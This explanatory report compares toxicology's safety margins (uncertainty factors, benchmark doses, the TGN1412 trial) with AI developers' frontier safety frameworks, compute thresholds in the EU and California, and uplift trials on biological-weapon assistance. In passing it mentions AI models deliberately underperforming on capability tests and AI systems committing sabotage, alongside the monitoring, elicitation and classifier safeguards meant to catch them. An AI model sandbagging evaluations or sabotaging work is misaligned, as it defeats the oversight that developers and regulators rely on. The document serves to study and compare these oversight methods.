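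Small studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs. If a dose harms 30 percent of treated rats and no untreated ones, researchers with 10 rats per group need at least 4 sick animals for a significant result, and about 65 percent of the time they will see fewer. They may then record the harmful dose as a NOAEL. With 50 rats per group, they need 5 sick animals and will almost always see more. So a company that pays for the smaller study will probably get the more lenient limit. EPA listed this among the method's shortcomings in 1993, but its panel still could not agree on a correction in 2002.

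The NOAEL also depends on which doses researchers test. If harm begins at 20 and they test only 1, 5 and 25, the NOAEL will be 5, an error that is at least on the cautious side.

### The benchmark dose

The benchmark dose method addresses the problem of small studies. Toxicologists first choose a modest level of effect, such as harm to an extra 10 percent of animals or a 5 percent loss of body weight. They fit a curve to the results at all the doses and find the dose at which it reaches that level. Then they take the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose, known as the BMDL, and divide it, instead of the NOAEL, by the uncertainty factors. EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023) lists this method alongside the NOAEL and the LOAEL as a way to derive a reference dose.

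A small study gives a wide confidence interval and therefore a low BMDL, so a company now gains by paying for a better study. The starting point also no longer has to be one of the tested doses. But the BMDL corresponds to a definite level of harm, and some members of EPA's panel worried that a level above 10 percent was too high to start from without a further factor.

A more basic limit of the method is that researchers can't fit the curve without at least one dose that had an effect. If every tested dose was harmless, the curve could start to rise just above the highest one or far above it.

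### Do multiplied factors add up to too much caution?

If each factor is cautious, their product is even more cautious. This is one of the main objections in the World Health Organization's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017). Reactor engineers use the root sum of squares to address the same problem for errors that add.

Suppose that for each gap in knowledge, the true correction is below 10 for 95 percent of chemicals and below 1 for half of them. Suppose also that the corrections are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve. With *k* gaps, a total factor of 10^√k then covers 95 percent of chemicals, but toxicologists who multiply together a factor of 10 for each gap use 10^k.

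| Gaps | Factors multiplied | Factor needed to cover 95% | Share of chemicals the product covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.95% |

With four gaps, the product is a hundred times larger than the 95 percent standard requires. WHO adds that regulators never specified the level of protection they wanted, so reference doses for different chemicals are not comparable. Regulators may end up focusing on the chemicals with the most cautious assessments and neglecting those that do the most damage.

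Martin and colleagues reject the idea that the factors are worst cases. The table is right only if each factor of 10 covers 95 percent of chemicals. They cite a comparison of 190 chemicals in which the tumour-causing doses for mice and rats differed by more than a factor of 10 for 20 percent of the chemicals. If each factor of 10 covered only 80 percent, two together would cover about 88 percent. So multiplying the factors gives a very cautious result only if each factor is already cautious.

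To settle the matter for a particular chemical, toxicologists can replace each fixed factor with a probability distribution. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, set out how to do this, in work that they developed alongside the WHO guidance. Regulators must first make three choices: the size of effect to prevent, the share of people who may still suffer it, and how confident they want to be. The dose that meets the first two choices is

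human dose = animal dose × B × V / (S × O)

B corrects for body size, and S corrects for the remaining differences between species. O covers other gaps, such as a short study. V is the ratio between the dose that affects a sensitive person and the dose that affects the median person. Each term has its own distribution, and a computer samples from all of them millions of times.

Chiu and Slob apply the method to a study in which a chemical reduced the body weight of rats. They ask what dose would cause a 5 percent loss in a person more sensitive than 99 percent of the population.

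| Dose that causes a 5% loss of weight | 90% interval, mg/kg/day | Ratio of top to bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In rats | 5.6 to 11 | 2 |
| In the median person | 0.53 to 5.5 | 10 |
| In the sensitive person | 0.031 to 1.4 | 45 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from variation between people. The dose at which the median person reacts is estimated to be about 2 to 42 times the dose at which a sensitive person reacts, and the conventional factor of 10 is well inside that range.

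The bottom of the last interval, 0.031, can serve as a reference dose. At that dose, regulators can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of people would lose 5 percent of their weight. The conventional method gives 5.6/100, or 0.056, which is nearly twice as high. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) reports a similar gap for HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical. Its conventional reference dose is 0.001 mg/kg/day, and its probabilistic one is 0.0005. In both cases the conventional method was less cautious, even though the probabilistic standard allows up to 1 percent of people to suffer the effect. Two chemicals are too few to generalize from, but they are evidence against the view that the usual factors are always excessive.

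Regulators have been slow to change. EPA had not formally adopted a probabilistic approach by 2026. The European Food Safety Authority still considered 100 an appropriate default in *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (2022). Although the evidence for that default had not changed, the authority also calculated the probability that people's margin would fall below 500, because malformations of the skull and face are so severe.

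### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received TGN1412, an experimental antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. They developed a life-threatening cytokine storm, a runaway release of the molecules that drive inflammation, and some were permanently injured, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design.

The researchers had looked for a safe starting dose in the usual way. Monkeys had received 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks, and *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, reports that the researchers took this dose as the NOAEL. The volunteers' dose was 500 times lower, according to *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of how drug developers predict human doses. That works out to 0.1 mg/kg. The margin was five times the traditional safety factor of 100.

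T cells, which help direct the immune system, normally need two signals before they act, one from a fragment of a suspected invader and one through a receptor called CD28. The antibody TGN1412 bound to CD28 so effectively that it could activate T cells without the fragment, as *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains. The researchers considered monkeys a suitable test because they also have CD28. But the receptor's distribution on one class of T cells differs between monkeys and people, and the monkeys did not react in the same way. *Living in LALA land* suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because the antibody also has to attach to other cells by its tail, and researchers seem to have underestimated that step.

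A factor of 500 allows for people being 500 times as sensitive as monkeys to the same effect, but it gives no such assurance about an effect the monkeys could not show. A high safety factor on an aircraft has the same weakness when engineers misunderstand the design.

Testing more species doesn't always help. In a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine, five people died and two needed liver transplants. Tests in several animal species had not revealed the danger, because the damage depended on a transporter found only in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy.

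After the TGN1412 trial, an expert group under Gordon Duff recommended changes to first trials in people, and the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline. For high-risk biological drugs, developers now start from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. They expose human cells to the drug, find the lowest concentration that has any measurable effect, harmful or not, and estimate the dose that would have the same small effect in a person. The guideline also calls for tests on human tissue and for giving the drug to one volunteer before the others.

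Developers can use the MABEL method without knowing where harm begins. They look for the dose at which the drug first shows activity in a human system, start near it, and raise the dose in steps as they learn more. The starting dose may be lower than necessary, but *Immunocytokines in cancer* (2026) still recommends MABEL as the main approach for drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, with the NOAEL as a complement. It also describes growing use of computer models where MABEL gives a very cautious dose.

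### Substances with no safe dose

A reference dose makes sense only if some doses are low enough to do no harm. EPA assumes such doses exist because the body has reserves. An organ may have many cells that do the same job, and a chemical has to destroy a large share of them before the person suffers.

Cancer may begin differently. A few molecular events in a single cell can start uncontrolled growth, so in theory even a tiny dose of a carcinogen adds a small risk. *Estimating Risk from Ambient Concentrations of Acrolein across the United States* gives a statistical argument for the same conclusion. Some people develop cancer without the chemical. If the chemical adds to processes already under way in the body, a slightly higher dose will cause cancer in a few more people.

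For such substances, EPA traditionally uses a linear no-threshold model. Toxicologists find a dose with a measurable risk and draw a straight line from it to zero risk at zero dose. Chiu and Slob illustrate this with stomach tumours in mice. After correction for body size, the line gives a 1 percent risk at 0.022 mg/kg/day and a 1 in 10,000 risk at 0.00022 mg/kg/day. On the same line, a 1 in a million risk corresponds to 0.0000022 mg/kg/day. Cutting the dose tenfold cuts the risk tenfold, so no margin below the tested doses brings the risk to zero.

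The straight line is a guess about doses that nobody can study, and it isn't always cautious. If tumours arise by chance, Chiu and Slob's probabilistic method gives an interval of 0.0062 to 0.17 for the dose that carries a 1 percent risk. The linear estimate of 0.022 is more than three times the lower end of that interval.

Some scientists think regulators should treat many other chemicals in a similar way. Even if everyone has a threshold, thresholds differ, and illness or exposure to other chemicals may already have brought some people close to theirs. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (2023) argues that a small extra dose would then always harm somebody in a large population. A consensus statement from the same year, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, recommends replacing reference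 doses with doses tied to a stated level of risk, unless there are enough data to show a threshold for the whole population.

When a chemical has no threshold, regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. In a country of 300 million, a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 3,000 people harmed, and a risk of 1 in a million means 300. Toxicologists can estimate the dose for either risk, but they can't use their data to decide which risk is acceptable. EPA separates the scientific estimate from the policy decision even for chemicals that have a reference dose. Scientists derive that dose, and officials then set a legal limit that may be higher or lower, after weighing costs, benefits and legal requirements. The standard is "an ample margin of safety" under the Clean Water Act and protection "to the extent feasible" under the Safe Drinking Water Act, so the same chemical can have one reference dose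 and several legal limits.

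## What margins do AI companies' frameworks and AI laws contain?

Toxicologists state their safety margins as numbers that anyone can look up and dispute. Among the leading AI companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's has included such a number. Anthropic put it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and removed it thirteen months later. Newer frameworks and laws call for early warnings, strong arguments or "appropriate" margins from developers, but don't specify how large the margin should be.

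### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its current model, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that Anthropic treated as early signs of an ability to replicate itself. The company had to make such a model's weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal before training it, and could deploy it only after world-class experts had tried and failed to extract catastrophic help from it.

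Level 3 was the threshold of concern, and the tripwire was a set of tests meant to trigger somewhat below it. Anthropic measured the distance between the two in effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given performance, a model trained with 10^25 operations under that method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 operations. In practice, the company would estimate effective compute from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen.

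Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval because a model's effective compute could grow by almost that much before the next test.

Suppose level 3 begins at an effective compute of T, and a sixfold buffer sets the tests' trigger at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test, so nobody acts. By the next test its effective compute has quadrupled to about 0.67 T. It can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches level 3, and Anthropic wanted that room so that training could safely continue during testing. With a fourfold buffer, the model would already be at level 3 when the second test began.

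| Buffer | Interval between tests | Worst case when the triggering test begins | Room left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 4x | T | None |
| 6x | 4x | 0.67 T | 1.5x |
| 6x | 2x | 0.33 T | 3x |

Anthropic suggested the twofold interval as a possibility for more dangerous models.

A factor of 1.5 gives testers little time. In a training run that uses compute at a steady rate, going from 4 units of compute to 6 takes two-thirds as long as going from 1 to 4. If the fourfold increase took six weeks, testers have four weeks, and they may need to fine-tune the model before testing it.

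The same factor of 1.5 would also have to cover any abilities the testers failed to draw out of the model. Suppose a determined user can get as much from the model as the testers could get from one with twice the effective compute. Multiplying that 2 by the factor of 4 between tests gives 8, which is more than 6, so the model is in effect past level 3 before the triggering test begins. Anthropic tried to deal with this separately by counting a model as level 3 if it could gain the dangerous ability through extra training, tools or prompting that cost less than 1 percent of the original training. But it acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

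Most of the buffer therefore allowed for overshoot, and none of it covered the possibility that serious harm begins below level 3. The calculation resembles the last step in setting a reactor trip, which engineers take after someone else has established the safety limit.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that its buffer was too large. If a model triggered the tests but a closer look showed that it was still more than a factor of six away from level 3, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If a model had passed level 3 unnoticed, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

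### Why nobody could measure the buffer

To build a sixfold buffer, testers have to find the score at which a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, which requires knowing how fast the dangerous ability grows with compute. A model's ability to predict text tends to improve along a smooth curve, but its ability to help someone make a weapon may not.

Suppose that three models, each with four times the effective compute of the one before, score 10, 20 and 30 percent on a test, and that 50 percent corresponds to level 3. A sixfold buffer in effective compute is about 1.3 fourfold steps. If each step keeps adding 10 points, the buffer equals 13 points and the test should trigger at 37 percent. If the next steps add 25 points each, the buffer equals 32 points and the test should have triggered at 18 percent, which the latest model has already passed. Testers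 who have only the three scores cannot tell which case they are in.

In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. This is only limited reassurance, because a buffer matters most when capabilities stop improving smoothly. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

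Anthropic then replaced the numerical buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" for confident predictions about the precise buffer. It kept the fourfold interval and doubled the time limit between tests to six months.

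Dropping a number that nobody could measure was more honest than keeping it, but the number had been useful. Because the company had committed to a factor of six, its own review could find that it had fallen short, and a vaguer commitment would have been much harder to fail.

### Arguments in place of a number

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026. It has four capability thresholds, all described in words, and for each one Anthropic recommends what any frontier developer should be able to show.

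| Capability | Where the threshold sits | What a developer should argue convincingly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel weapons | The model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team | The same, even for well-resourced groups |
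| Sabotage by AI systems | Heavily used AI systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | They will not do so |
| Automated research | AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

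Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards unconditionally, because it thinks one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors go ahead. Its own plans are separate and more modest. For known types of weapon, for example, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

Anthropic's policy contains no buffer and no list of tests for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet give that kind of detail in advance. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds. A developer can still leave a margin by requiring a better argument than the evidence calls for, but an outsider cannot tell how large that margin is.

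The sabotage threshold comes closest to having a margin built in. It applies as soon as sabotage is plausible. At first, the developer's argument can be fairly simple and rest mainly on what its AI systems are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer must add other support, such as restrictions on what the systems can reach, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. As with the ICES rule for fish stocks, an early trigger adds little burden because the first response is mild.

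The threshold for automated research, however, is very high. Anthropic illustrates it with a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace of progress would mean 81-fold growth a year. A model line would use up the old sixfold buffer in about ten months at the baseline rate. At the doubled rate, it would take about five months, less than the longest permitted gap between risk reports. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

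### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
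| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months |

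A model at the High level needs strong security. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

OpenAI's framework specifies no distance between a test result and a threshold, but it includes caution at several points. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI can use a conservative upper bound for its real ability. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score can lead to slower and more thorough tests, such as laboratory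 studies. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal decision.

OpenAI's High threshold can also act as a tripwire for its Critical threshold. OpenAI says it has a High threshold for self-improvement because the large investments that Critical would demand need to be well advanced by then. The gap between the two levels is unknown in advance and can be short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed its Astra model at Critical in September, so the warning came about seven months ahead.

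OpenAI's framework is due for replacement or at least substantial revision. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would expand the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

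These changes move the checks earlier in a model's life, which reduces overshoot, but they don't settle how far below a dangerous capability the checks should begin.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, includes a buffer but does not specify its size. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. It designs early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests.

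Suppose a score of 80 marks the critical level, and scores have risen by at most 15 points between rounds of testing. An alert threshold of 65 is then just low enough for a model to reach it before the critical level, provided the next rise is no bigger than the earlier ones. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which may include tighter security and a reviewed argument that deployment is safe.

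In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic, a sixfold interval needs a buffer of more than sixfold in effective compute. The 2025 revision allowed more frequent tests or lower alert thresholds if progress sped up enough to make the buffer inadequate. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the company notices the acceleration before a model has passed through the buffer.

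METR lists the timing of tests, full elicitation, and conditions for halting development among the common elements of companies' policies. These are the parts of a margin that a company can control. The policies differ much more in whether they address the remaining distance to the danger line.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

European rules go further and make a margin part of the decision. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed.

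A signatory divides each systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin.

The Code fixes no size for the margin, which has to suit the risk in question. It does list the uncertainties that the company must take into account:

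- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers drew out too little of the model's ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them, disables them or subverts them.

The first two correspond closely to overshoot and the elicitation gap. The allowance for failing safeguards is a good addition, since a tripwire that triggers in time does little good if the safeguards it sets off don't work. Uncertainty about the danger line is not listed separately. A company could treat it as a possible error in the assessment, but it would have no past record of such estimates to consult.

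OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public response to both the Code and California's SB 53, commits the company to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. The only example it gives is that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI doing so again in August 2026. This rule creates a margin, but the margin shrinks as tests get better at ruling out a crossing, because the rule then triggers closer to the threshold.

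OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. If a much smaller disaster now counts as serious harm, the danger line is lower. The tripwires haven't moved, so the margin has shrunk, unless they were already lower than they needed to be.

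OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, one of the EU's categories, as exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better for this category than testing beforehand. If so, the company would learn about the danger from signs of misuse.

### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The EU and California both decide which models these duties apply to by counting the computing operations used in training. These thresholds mostly trigger assessment and disclosure, so legislators could make them broad.

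The EU starts by assuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, including the compute for later fine-tuning. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law does not require these thresholds to include a safety margin.

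The two laws' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which is more than Anthropic's entire buffer. Neither threshold is an estimate of where harm begins. A model far above either one might be harmless, and legislators accepted many such false alarms because each leads to a notification and an assessment rather than a cancelled release. Dangerous models that fall below the thresholds are a more serious problem than these false alarms.

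A threshold set as a fixed number of operations also becomes less conservative over time. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of baseline progress. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today, the EU threshold, would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, or one twenty-seventh as many. Effective compute was meant to correct for this, but regulators would find it much harder to verify than a raw count.

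Both laws provide for updates. The Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting in 2027. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds to decide which models its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

The table compares the thresholds and the reasons behind any margin.

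| Framework or law | Where the threshold sits | What it triggers | Is a margin stated? | How is it justified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Level 3: substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | A pause in training unless safeguards are ready | Yes, sixfold in effective compute | It must exceed the fourfold interval between tests |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capabilities described in words | A strong argument for safety, recommended for the whole industry, and the company's own plans | No | Anthropic judged in 2024 that testing was too immature to fix a precise buffer |
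| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical levels in three areas | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No, but caution in testing | Tests show only a lower bound on capability |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds below Critical Capability Levels | A closer assessment and a response plan | Yes, without a size | It must cover progress until the next tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each company defines | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Yes, without a size | Models change, assessments err and safeguards fail |
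| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Notification, risk assessment and risk reduction | No | The threshold is a broad first filter |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations, with a revenue test for the heaviest duties | A published framework and reports | No | The threshold is a broad first filter |

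## What happens when a developer cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed?

A framework can produce a safety margin without a numerical buffer. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, safeguards apply once a developer can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, even without proof that the model is above it. Anthropic's policy worked this way in 2025. When the company first applied its stronger safeguards, it explained that the policy required them for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

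The size of the margin depends on how precise the tests are. Suppose the threshold is 70 on the invented scale and test errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A developer that wants 95 percent confidence can rule out a crossing only when the result is more than 1.645σ below 70, the same allowance that ICES makes for fish stocks. It can show that the model has crossed only when the result is more than 1.645σ above 70. Results between these two points fall in the grey zone, where nobody can show whether the risk is low or high.

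| σ | Safeguards start at | Developer can show a crossing at | Width of the grey zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 54 | 86 | 33 |
| 5 | 62 | 78 | 16 |
| 2 | 67 | 73 | 7 |

A narrower margin is reasonable when tests are better, because there is less error to allow for. But the calculation leaves out the elicitation gap, which makes every result too low, so the safeguards start late. It also leaves out the possibility that the threshold may be in the wrong place. If serious harm begins at 50, none of the triggers in the table is early enough.

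In practice nobody can calculate σ for the ability to help someone make a weapon, so ruling out a threshold means making an argument that satisfies the company's own decision-makers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how testing teams wrote up the evidence, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

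### Who carries the burden of proof

With an ordinary tripwire, the developer may continue until someone shows that a model has reached the stated level. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, the developer must show that the model has not reached that level, and must apply safeguards if the evidence is ambiguous.

Outside the company, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever says there is a danger. A competitor or government asked to accept costly restrictions will want evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade others to act. Inconclusive test results were enough to bind Anthropic itself, but in February 2026 the company conceded that its uncertainty about its own models made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

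### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 (level 3) safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. A model would cross the threshold for these safeguards if it could give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had found its previous model far enough below the threshold but expected later models to come close, so it started preparing the safeguards one model ahead.

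In one test, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups had 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an average score of 25 percent for the internet-only group and 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, for people with Opus 4, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set the threshold for this test at 2.8 times the internet-only average, or about 70 percent. The range for Opus 4, 50 to 76 percent, includes 70, so this test could not show that the model was below the threshold. People with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, plus or minus 11 points. The top of that range, 53 percent, is well below 70, and Anthropic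 left Sonnet 4 under its old safeguards.

Other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at certain steps, but it still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant's plan in the two-day test also contained a critical failure.

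Anthropic responded with classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It also applied more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The company said it might go back to the old safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

Nine months later, Anthropic had not been able to settle the question. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, and called the results ambiguous.

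### The laboratory trial

Anthropic did not name the trial. The closest public match is one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Anthropic staff helped design and run it, and the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The assessors didn't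 know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure, the models may have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial found signs that models helped modestly. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just under Anthropic's threshold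 of 2.8, but the two figures are not comparable because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans, while the trial measured laboratory work.

The trial was too small for the low success rates it found. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, which required about 75 people per group. If the true rate is 6.6 percent, detecting a doubling equally reliably would require about 350 people per group by the same formula.

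The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, but would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out.

The results surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict them, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk, according to a METR (2026) post by a member of the trial team. Respondents' forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once they saw the results and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. But the forecasters also thought that even if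 a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high. A clear laboratory result would therefore leave much of the argument about risk unsettled.

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic said it was still uncertain because it didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and testers had to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It had also stopped running its planning trial on its best models. Any model as capable as Opus 4 now gets the level 3 safeguards automatically, and Anthropic saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but automatic safeguards give Anthropic less reason to find out whether its strongest models are dangerous.

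More evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic published a long account of how people had misused its models. The account included possible efforts to build biological weapons, which the company had blocked, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the account before publication, said it contained examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. This makes the attackers less hypothetical, but it doesn't establish how much the models helped them. The threshold also describes people with basic training, not state-sponsored developers.

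The trigger had worked, but the main safeguard, the blocking classifiers, did not cover all users. From May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to the models without them.

### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

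OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that the company had never given a model this rating before.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. One of its staff told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. The company trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review.

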